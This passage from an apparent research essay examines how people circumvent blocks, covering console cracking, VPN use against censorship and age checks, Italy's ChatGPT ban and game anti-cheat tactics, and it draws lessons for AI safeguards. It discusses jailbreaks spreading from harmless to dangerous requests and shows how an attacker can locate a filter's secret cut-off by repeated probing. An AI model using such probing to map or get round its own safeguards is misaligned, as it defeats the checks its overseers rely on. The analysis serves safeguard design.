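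The main target, voices38, wrote on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal," and new cracks followed in October and November. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo obtained subpoenas against Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company behind Steam, but still could not identify the cracker. Discord had only the record of a deleted account, Reddit objected to the request, and Valve's records contained seven different email addresses and billing details from several countries. The lawsuit therefore seems to have scared off one group but not a more productive cracker. Neither response looks like provocation, though two cases are too few to rule it out.

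### Threatening the people who download

Most pirates only download what others have cracked, and the entertainment industry has spent years warning them not to. Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024), in *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages Explained by Gender and Attitudes*, tested whether such warnings backfire. They assigned 962 adults to read one of three messages taken from real campaigns, or none. Two of the messages were threatening. One, from the charity Crimestoppers, described the risk of viruses, fraud and data theft, and the other drew on a French government scheme that cut off people's internet access after two warnings. The third message was friendlier, explaining the harm to creative workers and pointing readers to legal services. The researchers then compared how much film and television participants intended to pirate with how much they had pirated before.

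The threatening messages had opposite effects on men and women. After one of them, women's intention to pirate fell by over 50%, while men's rose by 18%. The friendlier message had no significant effect on either group. The decrease among women and the increase among men were both largest in those who already approved of piracy.

Whether such a message backfires overall therefore depends on its audience. If men and women pirated equally, a 50% fall among women and an 18% rise among men would together reduce piracy by 16%. For total piracy to rise, men would have to account for more than about 2.8 times as much of it as women (50 divided by 18). An anti-piracy notice shown to everyone at a cinema would probably reduce piracy overall, but the same notice on a forum used mainly by young men who approve of piracy might increase it.

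This experiment comes closer to illegal behaviour than most research on reactance. But it too recorded intentions instead of actions, and it tested a threat without a block. For an AI developer, it is mainly relevant to whether a refusal should mention bans or the police.

### The PlayStation 3 as a test of provocation

Unlike most people who download pirated films, some console hobbyists can break a console's security themselves, and they have long claimed that Sony provoked them into it. When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, it let owners install Linux, a free operating system, through an option called OtherOS. Hobbyists wrote software for it, and researchers linked consoles into cheap supercomputers. Nobody publicly broke the console's security for more than three years, an unusually long time for a popular machine.

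Sony left OtherOS out of the slimmer model it introduced in September 2009. On 1 April 2010 it released an update that also removed the option from older consoles. Owners who declined the update lost access to online play. In August 2010 sellers began offering a device that let people play copied games. In December the hacker group fail0verflow told a conference in Berlin that Sony had made an elementary mistake in its cryptography, and showed that the console's main protection had failed. The following month George Hotz, already famous for unlocking the iPhone, published one of the console's most important secret keys.

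Fail0verflow said that it aimed to bring Linux back to every PlayStation 3. The group also argued that the most capable attackers usually want to run their own software, while pirates lack the skill to break a console themselves but can use what the hobbyists publish. On this view, letting hobbyists run their software legitimately removes their reason to attack and deprives pirates of their best source of exploits. By this argument, OtherOS had protected the PlayStation 3 for years until Sony removed it.

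At least some attackers wanted something specific and would have accepted a legitimate way to get it. In 2003, a group called Free-X offered to keep secret a weakness it had found in Microsoft's original Xbox if the company would approve a way to run Linux on the console. Microsoft would not negotiate, and the group published what it had found.

The order of events counts against the claim that Sony started the fight. Hotz announced his first success against the PlayStation 3 in January 2010, more than two months before Sony's update removed OtherOS, and he had used OtherOS to achieve it. Sony gave security as its reason for removing the option, so the restriction was partly a response to an attack made through the feature that was supposed to prevent such attacks. Supporters of the provocation theory can reply that Sony had already dropped Linux from the new model by then, but Hotz was working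 on an older console that still had it.

Even while OtherOS was available, hobbyists had a reason to attack the console, because Sony kept Linux from fully using the graphics hardware.

There are two other explanations for the timing. Sony's cryptographic mistake existed whether or not anyone was angry, and the damage was bound to be severe once someone looked in the right place. The console had also been on sale for over three years when Sony removed Linux, so attackers had had time to learn how it worked and there were many games that pirates wanted. The sellers of the August device were running a business, and their customers wanted free games more than Linux.

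Removing OtherOS probably brought some skilled people into the attack, since fail0verflow said so and had the ability to act on it. It is impossible to tell from one case how much sooner the console was hacked as a result. The hackers also had an incentive to describe their motives this way, because a campaign for Linux is easier to defend than a campaign for free games.

Sony's next step, suing Hotz in January 2011, produced a clearer example of retaliation. In April the activist collective Anonymous attacked Sony's websites and said it was protesting the lawsuit. Most participants had no need to run Linux on a console. They were punishing Sony on someone else's behalf, which Brehm's theory allows for as an indirect response to a lost freedom. Later that month intruders stole data from about 77 million accounts on Sony's online gaming service, but no one has established who they were, so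 the theft cannot count as evidence of provocation.

### The Xbox One and the case for an outlet

Microsoft took a different approach with the Xbox One, launched in November 2013. Since 2016, anyone has been able to switch an ordinary console into a developer mode that runs homemade software, originally for a registration fee of about $20. The mode cannot run games sold in shops, so it is no use to pirates. Hobbyists have used it mainly for emulators, which are programs that play games written for older machines.

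The original Xbox One's protection lasted more than twelve years after launch. In 2024 a researcher released a way to run unapproved software on one part of the system, but it did not open the console to game piracy. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a hardware attack that defeats the original model's protection and that Microsoft cannot fix with an update. The PlayStation 4 came out in the same month as the Xbox One and had no official outlet for homemade software. Fail0verflow had Linux running on it by the end of 2015.

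This comparison is the best support for the outlet theory, but developer mode cannot explain why nobody broke the Xbox One in its first two and a half years, because the mode did not reach the public until 2016. Until then, hobbyists had no more freedom on the Xbox One than on the PlayStation 4. Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk that the company had also designed the console to withstand attacks by its owners, who can open the case and tamper with the electronics. And pirates had less to gain from breaking it. The PlayStation 4 sold roughly twice as many units and had more games that were unavailable on a PC, where copying them would have been easier.

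Older consoles weaken the theory further. Sony sold an official Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, yet pirates still fitted huge numbers of those consoles with chips that let them play copied discs. The Nintendo Switch had no outlet for hobbyists and was hacked about a year after its 2017 launch, but the hack relied on a flaw in a chip that Nintendo had bought from another company. Across these cases, the quality of the security design explains more than the presence of an outlet. An outlet may still delay an attack by giving some of the most skilled people something better to do, and the Free-X offer suggests that this can matter when they have already found a weakness.

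Developer mode works because Microsoft could give hobbyists what they wanted without helping pirates. An AI developer can offer a similar outlet to users who enjoy making a chatbot swear or play a villain, but not to a security engineer who needs working attack code, because a criminal would want the same code. Trusted-access programmes, which relax some safeguards for vetted users, therefore have to distinguish between people rather than between requests.

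## Censorship and web filters: blocks that people notice and blocks that they do not

Getting round a blocked website takes far less skill than breaking a games console's security, and almost anyone can do it. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a person's internet traffic through a computer somewhere the block does not apply. Governments have blocked popular services for whole populations overnight, and researchers have measured how many people then turned to VPNs, switched to something else or gave up. Some governments also hide their censorship, so the evidence includes restrictions that most people never noticed.

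### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), sorted online censorship into three types by how it works. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say. Friction means making information harder, but not impossible, to reach, for instance by blocking a website, filtering search results or deleting posts. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people get distracted or confused.

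Fear works only if people know about the threat, whereas friction often works better if they don't notice it. A page might fail to load because of a censor or a poor connection, and most people click on something else without wondering which. Roberts wrote in *China is weaponizing online distraction* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) that friction and flooding steer users elsewhere "without making it obvious that they are affected by censorship".

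Friction makes information harder to get, and even a little is enough to deter most people, who have little interest in politics, according to Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Journalists and activists will make the extra effort, and New Books Network's summary of Roberts's book *Censored* explains that the Chinese government uses fear mainly against them. It therefore doesn't have to threaten the majority, who might resent a threat.

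A block can work even when it is easy to get around. In 2014 an estimated 0.026% of internet users in mainland China posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where the government did not block it. The Hong Kong rate was about 65 times as high, although mainlanders could get a VPN fairly easily and the authorities did not punish people for using one. The effort of getting around the block may not explain the whole gap, since mainlanders also had fewer friends on Twitter.

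Roberts's later review article, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), argues that people resist censorship only if they know about it, want the information and can get round the block. Authoritarian governments have responded by making censorship less noticeable and by reducing demand for what they censor. Hidden safeguards in AI products also rely on people not noticing them.

### The Instagram block of 2014

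In late September 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins over changes to the electoral system. On 29 September the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland, apparently to stop pictures of the protests from spreading. Millions of people there had been using it, mostly to share everyday photographs.

Some Instagram users tag their posts with a location, which allowed Roberts and a colleague to count people who got round the block. Nobody on the mainland could now reach Instagram without a VPN or similar tool, so anyone who tagged a post there had evaded the censors. The researchers collected about 419,000 tagged posts from September and October. In this sample, an average of 6,368 people a day posted from the mainland before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many. The researchers estimated that between 8 and 16 million people in total had circumvented the block,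 based on rough assumptions about how many users post and how many tag their location.

Some of these people must already have had a VPN, but many got one that day. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. On one Instagram discussion forum, users were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

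Someone who gets a VPN to reach one blocked site can reach all the others too. The number of people in China opening Twitter accounts rose more than sixfold on the day of the block. Views of banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also jumped, though the researchers could not separate mainland readers from those elsewhere. They call this spillover a gateway effect. Blocking one mostly apolitical site had led many people to material the government had kept from them for years.

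Some of the effect lasted until at least July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among the Chinese-language Twitter users who discussed his death, the researchers found about three times as many who had joined in the week after the Instagram block as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so the people who joined then were only half as likely as other new users to discuss him, but there were so many of them that political discussion still grew.

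An AI user might similarly learn a jailbreak to get a harmless request past a safeguard, then find that it also unlocks dangerous subjects. Few jailbreaks work as broadly as a VPN, but if one did, a safeguard that blocked many harmless requests would give ordinary people a reason to learn it.

### Anger or habit?

Censorship can backfire by publicising the information it tries to suppress, which is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand. When France's intelligence agency reportedly tried to have part of a Wikipedia article removed, the article became the most viewed on the French site. Stories like this are a poor guide to how often censorship backfires, because people rarely hear about the attempts that succeed.

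Reactance could produce a similar backlash, but the Instagram block doesn't look like an example of reactance or backlash. Instagram lost almost half its daily users, whereas new users should have joined if the ban had made it more attractive. The people who stayed were those who had received the most likes and comments, and so had the most to lose by leaving. The newcomers to Twitter were not obviously angry at the government either. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% among existing users in China.

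Interest in the protests doesn't explain the rush to Twitter any better. Mainland sign-ups hardly rose during the first days of the protests, and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump when mainland sign-ups did rise. Roberts and her colleague conclude that most people just wanted to carry on with what they had been doing the day before.

They may be right, but the evidence can't fully separate habit from anger. Brehm's theory also predicts that the heaviest users will resist most, as frequent drivers did over an uncertain speed limit, and nobody asked the people downloading VPNs how they felt. The data show that a block can cause mass circumvention without creating new interest in the forbidden thing, but they don't rule out that annoyance helped motivate people to go to the trouble of installing a VPN.

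The two explanations imply different remedies. An angry user might respond to a politer notice or to a stated reason for the block, but a habitual user needs another way to do the same thing, which a politer notice won't supply.

### Free access that few people used

If many people want what censorship blocks, they should use uncensored internet access as soon as they get it. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving some university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracking what the students read and believed over 18 months. The study included 1,800 students, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

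Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to look at foreign news. According to a summary of the study by Lantern, a maker of circumvention software, these students could earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* for four months. After the payments stopped, they still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only access. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

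The students' low demand could therefore change. They had not known what they were missing, and some valued it once they knew. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association.

The students in the experiment ignored a free way past the firewall, whereas the Instagram study found that millions of people went looking for one. This may be because the students had grown up without the sites they could now reach, while the Instagram users had just lost one they used. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, points out that the Instagram users could have installed a VPN at any time before the block to visit Twitter or Facebook, but did so only when they lost a site they already used.

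The two cases differed in content as well as suddenness. The students had access to news, while the Instagram users wanted photographs and contact with friends. People may be keener on entertainment than on politics regardless of how a block begins. A clean test would block the same service gradually for some people and overnight for others. China came close to the gradual version with Google, slowing the service for years after a dispute with the company in 2010 before blocking it completely in 2014. The aim may have been to wean users off Google without driving them to VPNs, but nobody outside the government knows.

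Roberts and her colleague expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace, and evasion carries little risk of punishment. The first condition fits the prediction from Brehm's theory that newly tightened safeguards provoke more resistance than long-standing refusals, but it is based on what people did when a real service disappeared.

### Crisis and punishment

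Circumvention can also rise when nobody has lost a service. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) examines a period when the pandemic made people follow the news more closely. The number of Twitter users posting from China rose 1.4-fold as soon as Wuhan went into lockdown in January 2020, according to Lantern's summary, and remained 10% above its earlier level in the long term. About 320,000 new users joined because of the crisis.

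As in 2014, people who crossed the firewall for one reason came across unrelated sensitive material. But this time they crossed because they had a new need for information, which did not depend on the government taking anything away. A chart of attacks on an AI system could therefore mislead readers about what caused a rise. If a developer tightened a safeguard on virology during an epidemic, attempts to get past it might rise sharply just because more people had questions about viruses.

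In Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls crises and sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel" of friction. At those times, people who would normally accept a small inconvenience are willing to overcome it.

Fear can still deter people when friction fails, because it makes trying riskier rather than harder. Stern and Hassid found in 2012 that Chinese journalists often could not tell which subjects were off limits, and that the more cautious among them responded by censoring themselves. These journalists knew that the state punished people, so the repression was visible even though its boundary was not. Unlike an anonymous teenager with a VPN, they had careers to lose, so their silence does not show how people respond to a block when they expect no penalty.

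### Age checks on pornography sites

Western governments have recently provided a large test of visible blocks. In January 2023, Louisiana began to require pornography websites to verify that their visitors were adults, and 24 other US states followed. In most of those states, Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors rather than check their ages. Its biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, are based abroad and ignored the laws.

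When Pornhub withdrew from Texas, searches for VPNs there quadrupled within hours, according to a CNN analysis carried by KRDO. They had started to fall by the next morning. A spike like this shows that people noticed the block, but not how many got past it or kept trying.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period. For each state with an age-verification law, the researchers combined data from states without one into a "synthetic" comparison state that had followed the same trend before the law took effect. Three months after, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than the comparison predicted, searches for its largest non-compliant competitor were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The pattern held across 3,200 estimates using different methods and comparison groups.

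These percentages can't be added or compared directly, because each is relative to a different starting level. A 23.6% rise in searches for VPNs could represent many more or many fewer people than a 51% fall in searches for Pornhub. Google also infers where a search comes from using the internet address. Someone already using a VPN appears to be in another state, so the data for their own state omits the most successful circumventers.

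Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got round this problem by using a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to let a research company record their browsing. The company knew where each device was based, even when a VPN disguised its location. Of every 100 hours that people spent on the top 25 pornography sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never complied with the laws. The other 50 were on sites that did restrict access. After the restrictions, about 30 of those 50 hours stayed on the same sites, 10 moved to non-compliant sites and 10 stopped.

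So roughly 60% of the restricted viewing continued through circumvention, 20% moved to less regulated sites and 20% ended. These are shares of viewing time, not of people. Among devices that visited pornography sites at all, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. If heavy users were the most willing to install a VPN, as they were in China, the share of people who circumvented could be much smaller than 60%. Brown and colleagues also had to infer VPN use from the time people in blocked states still spent on blocked sites, and people may have spent a little of that time looking at the notice that announced the block.

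The result is bad for the laws but doesn't support the idea that a ban makes people want something more. Total viewing fell by about 10% on the leading sites, and no group that Brown and colleagues examined watched significantly more. Use of Pornhub dropped in the first week and then hardly changed over the two months they tracked. People seem to have decided quickly whether the site was worth the trouble of a VPN. Circumvention should have grown if repeated blocks had made them steadily more determined, or shrunk if they had become resigned.

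The people who switched sites mostly went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25, although opponents of such laws often warn of one. Blocked users don't need obscure sites when a large, familiar alternative is available. This suggests that many people blocked by a strict chatbot would switch to the best-known lenient one. If they did, and the lenient chatbot had no safeguards, the strict chatbot's safeguards would do little for overall safety.

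The panel included only adults, although the laws aim to protect children. Young adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers might do the same. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in others. Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

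The United Kingdom brought in age checks for pornography in July 2025, and many older teenagers already knew how to avoid them. City, University of London's *Four in five UK 16 and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography* (2021) found that 46% of the 16- and 17-year-olds surveyed had used a VPN or Tor, a network that hides its users' location. They may have used these tools for other purposes. But people who already have a VPN don't need to search for or download one, so counts of searches and downloads after a block understate how many people can get round it.

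### Australia's ban on social media for under-16s

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Children's own reports suggest a much smaller change than the account removals do.

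eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published survey results in July 2026 that compare the period before the ban with March 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. If nearly all account holders used their accounts, the share using social media without one must have risen from about 34% to 39%. Some children who lost their accounts apparently went on watching without logging in.

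The main analysis covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Other surveys found similar results. The News International's *Australia's teen social media ban fails, 85% still online* (2026) summarises a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 teenagers aged 12 to 15, 85% of whom were still using the platforms after three months. A survey by the research company Pureprofile found that 78% of under-16s were still on social media after six months, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026).

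Many of the Australian children behind the figure of about 80% had nothing to circumvent, so the figure overstates how many circumvented the ban. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that no platform had asked them to prove their age. Moon (2026) points out in *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds* that platforms often relied on the age users declared. In the Pureprofile survey, only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned to estimate their age, and nearly half of those had passed as over 16.

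Most children used social media just as often after Australia's ban as before it, according to FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). The share who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, perhaps because fewer of their friends had accounts. A forbidden-fruit effect would have raised that share. The ban ought to have been ideal for provoking reactance, especially among teenagers, because it was famous, much debated and easy to ignore. But these results are only weak evidence against reactance, because a child whose account still works has lost no freedom.

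Pureprofile found that some children moved to Discord and YouTube Kids, which the ban does not cover. They do not seem to have turned to chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

eSafety also found that after the ban, parents of some groups of children, particularly girls and those aged 10 to 12, were less aware of their children's social media use. A restriction that fails to stop people can still lead them to hide what they do. Blocked users of an AI system could likewise learn to disguise their requests, which would make the developer's logs even less reliable.

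### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI was collecting personal data. The service was only four months old, but some Italian programmers complained online that it had already become an essential part of their working day.

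Within weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France (*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, 2023). They used public records for more than 8,000 programmers from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, programmers in Italy were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of a program. Their output then recovered, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had briefly lost time looking for ways around the ban.

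This result became well known, but it was fragile. Only about 2.4% of the programmers released anything on a given day, so halving the rate meant a fall of 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

The economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and measured output differently. They found no significant overall effect of the ban on the quantity or quality of Italians' output. But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT at the time often gave faulty code, which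 beginners found hard to spot. The ban may also have removed a distraction.

The evidence on circumvention held up better, and both versions of the paper report a jump. The economists measured it by comparing Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 percentage points higher than they expected, on a scale where 100% is the highest level in the period. Over the whole working week, it averaged about 21 points higher. The number of people using Tor through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, but ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

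Searches for VPNs died down within days, but use of the unlisted Tor entry points stayed high all week. The drop in searches would be expected if people had found a tool that worked and no longer needed to look for one. We cannot tell from the data what share of Italy's ChatGPT users got back in, because the economists could not see daily VPN use or connect it to ChatGPT.

Other AI tools were still available, including GitHub Copilot, a coding tool. Some people evidently preferred to go to the trouble of getting back to the product they knew. This fits the habit explanation, but irritation at the regulator could have led to the same searches.

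A ban on a whole service is much easier to get around than a safeguard inside it. Italians with a VPN regained full access to ChatGPT, but a VPN doesn't change what a model will answer. If a developer abruptly tightened a filter on work that people did every day, as has happened with some AI products, just as many people might look for a way around it, but far fewer would find one. The rest would have to give up or switch to a competitor. In the American data on pornography sites, about as much viewing moved to competitors as stopped.

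## What a visible block tells the attacker: evidence from game anti-cheat

People who wanted to get back to Instagram or ChatGPT didn't need to know how the block worked, because a VPN got round it. Attackers have a harder job when a safeguard inspects what they do and they don't know what it looks for. They can find out by trying something, seeing whether the safeguard stops it, changing it and trying again. An immediate, specific block helps them, whether or not they are angry, because it shows which attempt failed.

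Makers of online games have struggled with this problem for decades. Cheat developers sell programs that aim a player's gun or show opponents through walls, and they have to keep checking that these programs get past each game's anti-cheat software. Several game companies therefore avoid revealing to cheaters exactly when they were caught.

### How many answers an attacker needs

Suppose a filter scores each user action and blocks any that scores above a secret cut-off, which could be at any of 1,024 points on a scale. An attacker who sees each block immediately can test the middle of the scale, learn which half contains the cut-off, and repeat the process on that half. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough to find the cut-off (2^10 = 1,024). Doubling the number of points adds only one more test.

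Random errors make each answer less informative. If a share p of the answers are wrong, each carries at most 1 − H(p) times as much information as a reliable one, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). With 10% of answers wrong, the attacker needs about 19 answers instead of ten. With 30% wrong, the attacker needs about 84, and with 50% wrong, the answers carry no information. Errors also harm the company, because a filter that is wrong 10% of the time lets through a tenth of what it should stop and blocks a tenth of what it should allow.

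Delay leaves the answers accurate but makes the attacker wait for them. If each answer takes two weeks, ten tests in a row take twenty weeks. An attacker in a hurry can run 31 tests at once, which divides the scale into 32 parts, and finish in two rounds. That takes four weeks but uses 62 tests instead of ten. Finishing in a single round would take 1,023 tests. If every failed test loses the attacker an account, the attacker must either search slowly or use up more accounts.

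Real systems rarely have one simple scale, and attackers may not know what the system measures, so their search is usually harder than this. But they need to find only one gap, not the whole boundary.

### Instagram's restricted hashtags

Instagram users got similarly quick and easy feedback when the company restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Searches for some tags stopped returning results, while others carried a warning. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings grew more elaborate over time.

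We would expect this if users were learning from the filter. Anyone could search for a tag and see within seconds whether it still worked. The communities that used the new spellings also showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts contained more material about self-harm.

The restrictions may not have caused that difference. The most committed members were probably the most likely to follow a community to a new spelling, while those with a passing interest dropped out. In that case the restrictions would have left a smaller, more extreme group, much as friction does in Roberts's account of censorship. The study is better evidence that people adapt to a visible filter than that the filter made them more extreme.

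### Delayed bans

Riot Games makes the shooter Valorant and the team battle game League of Legends, and protects both with anti-cheat software called Vanguard. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Riot data engineer Chavez explains that the company often detects a cheater immediately but waits before banning them. If Riot banned cheaters at once, a cheat developer could alter the cheat, get a new account and see whether that account was banned too. After a few tries, the developer would know what Vanguard was detecting. Delaying bans slows this process, so each detection method stays useful for longer.

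Riot Games blocks many cheats outright. When an obvious block would make its method too easy to study, the company detects the cheat silently and acts later.

Delaying bans harms other players. According to Riot Games, League cheaters once played more than 45 games before a ban and now play fewer than ten, and most of the remaining delay is deliberate. A League match has ten players, so a cheater who lasts nine games can affect up to 81 other people. Valorant players lose ranking points to cheaters whom Riot has already identified, and Chavez describes a planned feature to return the points after the ban. Before the ban, honest players see a cheater go unpunished and may conclude that nobody is acting.

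Bans also create demand for other accounts, and some cheaters steal them. Riot eventually reverses 4% of its Valorant cheating bans because someone other than the owner had taken over the account.

Hiding when a cheat is detected doesn't keep the detection method secret forever, so companies have to keep adding new methods. Riot Games reported that cheating in Valorant rose noticeably during a holiday period when it released no updates, then fell rapidly once work resumed. Riot attributes the rise to the pause in updates, though players also have more free time during the holidays.

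AI may weaken the case for delay. In *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, Koskinas, who also works on Vanguard, reports that coding agents have produced more cheats than ever, many of them unique to one user. An agent can easily rewrite a cheat between tests, although the user still needs accounts to test it on. Riot has responded by concentrating on the ways cheats get into the operating system, which are far fewer than the cheats themselves. According to Koskinas, about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across the two games have a cheater.

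### Penalties inside the game

Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, sometimes keeps cheaters in the game and makes their cheats useless. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2022) describes three such penalties. Damage Shield weakens cheaters' shots, Cloaking hides opponents from them, and Disarm takes away their weapons. Meanwhile, Activision studies the cheats to catch others using similar software. Bans are still its main deterrent, and it had issued more than 180,000 since its previous update, often in large waves.

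Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes new decoy characters that only cheaters can perceive. The company uses them to confuse confirmed cheaters and to secretly test suspects, since an honest player cannot react to an invisible character. The company says its penalties keep cheaters "occupied, in the dark, and unable to harm your in-game experience."

These penalties are only partly secret. Activision has described them in detail, and a player under Damage Shield eventually realises what is happening. But cheaters don't get a prompt, clear signal that links detection to something they just did. Activision also admits that it enjoys annoying cheaters, which partly conflicts with keeping them unaware.

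Player reports of cheating fell while the penalties were active. Activision acknowledges that this could be because it had banned cheaters or because disarmed cheaters no longer bothered anyone, so the fall doesn't show that fewer people were cheating. The company also abandoned one penalty, Quicksand, which slowed cheaters down and scrambled their controls, because seeing it distracted honest players.

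Blizzard, Activision's sister company, notes in a later Call of Duty update that the system often removes cheaters from a match immediately and only sometimes uses private penalties. In 2023, Activision also began detecting devices that give players an unfair advantage, for example by altering the controls, and openly warning the devices' owners. Use of the devices fell by 59% in two weeks. But Activision measured the fall with the same detection system that cheat makers were by then trying to evade, so some devices may have still been in use but gone undetected.

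### Matching suspects with each other

Activision also puts suspicious accounts into a separate pool, where they play mainly against each other. This protects most players without requiring proof of cheating. But the penalty is secret, and Windows Central reports that some players took a slow connection or a match full of obvious cheaters as a sign that Activision had penalised them.

Some of them may have been right. According to Insider Gaming, Activision disclosed that 75% of the players in the pool were there because of someone in their party, and stressed that being there did not make anyone a confirmed cheater. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) announced that the company would start notifying players when it moved them to the pool. A suspect can learn something from the notice, but it also lets an innocent player leave the party that caused the problem.

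Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026) goes further, explaining that players whose PCs fail a security check can use only a small selection of game modes until they pass. The company can safely disclose this rule because the obvious way to satisfy it is to secure the computer, which is what Activision wants. Riot imposes similar requirements on suspicious accounts, and Koskinas reports that most cheaters abandon the account rather than comply.

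Visible penalties also make mistakes easier to correct. In September 2026 Ricochet banned the professional player FormaL during a test of a new Call of Duty game. His team complained publicly, and Activision quickly reversed the ban and fixed the fault (Parreno, *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*, 2026). Parreno asks whether a player without an audience would have got the same treatment. A secret penalty would have been harder to challenge, because FormaL might never have known about it.

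### Valve's trap

In February 2023 Valve announced that it had permanently banned more than 40,000 accounts from its battle game Dota 2 for using software that read information the game kept hidden from players. Once Valve understood how the software worked, it added a section of data that the cheats would read but the game never would in normal play. Valve could then identify cheaters by which accounts read the data. CGMagazine's *Dota 2 ‘Honey Pot’ Trap Exposes & Bans 40K Cheaters* quotes Valve as having "extremely high confidence that each ban would stand."

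The trap worked because cheaters could not tell when they had triggered it. If the first accounts had been banned within minutes, a cheat developer could have warned customers or changed the cheat. *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota* (Kerr, 2023) reports that Valve instead issued the bans over several weeks and fixed the underlying flaw. In the meantime, cheaters kept their advantage, and honest players could not know that Valve was collecting evidence. Such a trap also loses much of its value once the company reveals it, because cheat developers then know what to avoid.

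### Did stronger protection shrink the market?

Cheats are sold, so their prices roughly indicate how hard they are to make. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites selling cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. Subscriptions cost between $10 and $240 a month. They estimated that the sites had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earned $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, by multiplying each site's traffic by a standard range for the share of online visitors who buy something.

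They then ran 14 tests on the anti-cheat software of 11 popular shooters and ranked the games by the results. Cheats tended to cost more for games with stronger protection (a correlation of 0.948), while a game's popularity was almost unrelated to price (−0.101). The researchers also spent 37 days tracking the status pages where sellers list whether their cheats work. Cheats for Valorant, the best-protected game, worked 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for Battlefield 1, the worst-protected. The correlation between protection and working time was −0.765.

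Downtime raises the effective price of a cheat. A hypothetical cheat that sells for $100 a month but works only half the time costs $200 per month of working use.

Yet people could buy a cheat for every game in the study, and all but one game had at least one cheat that worked throughout the 37 days. Better-protected games did not have fewer cheats on sale (a correlation of 0.358). The researchers found 17 for Valorant and only three for Battlefield 1, though far fewer people still play Battlefield 1.

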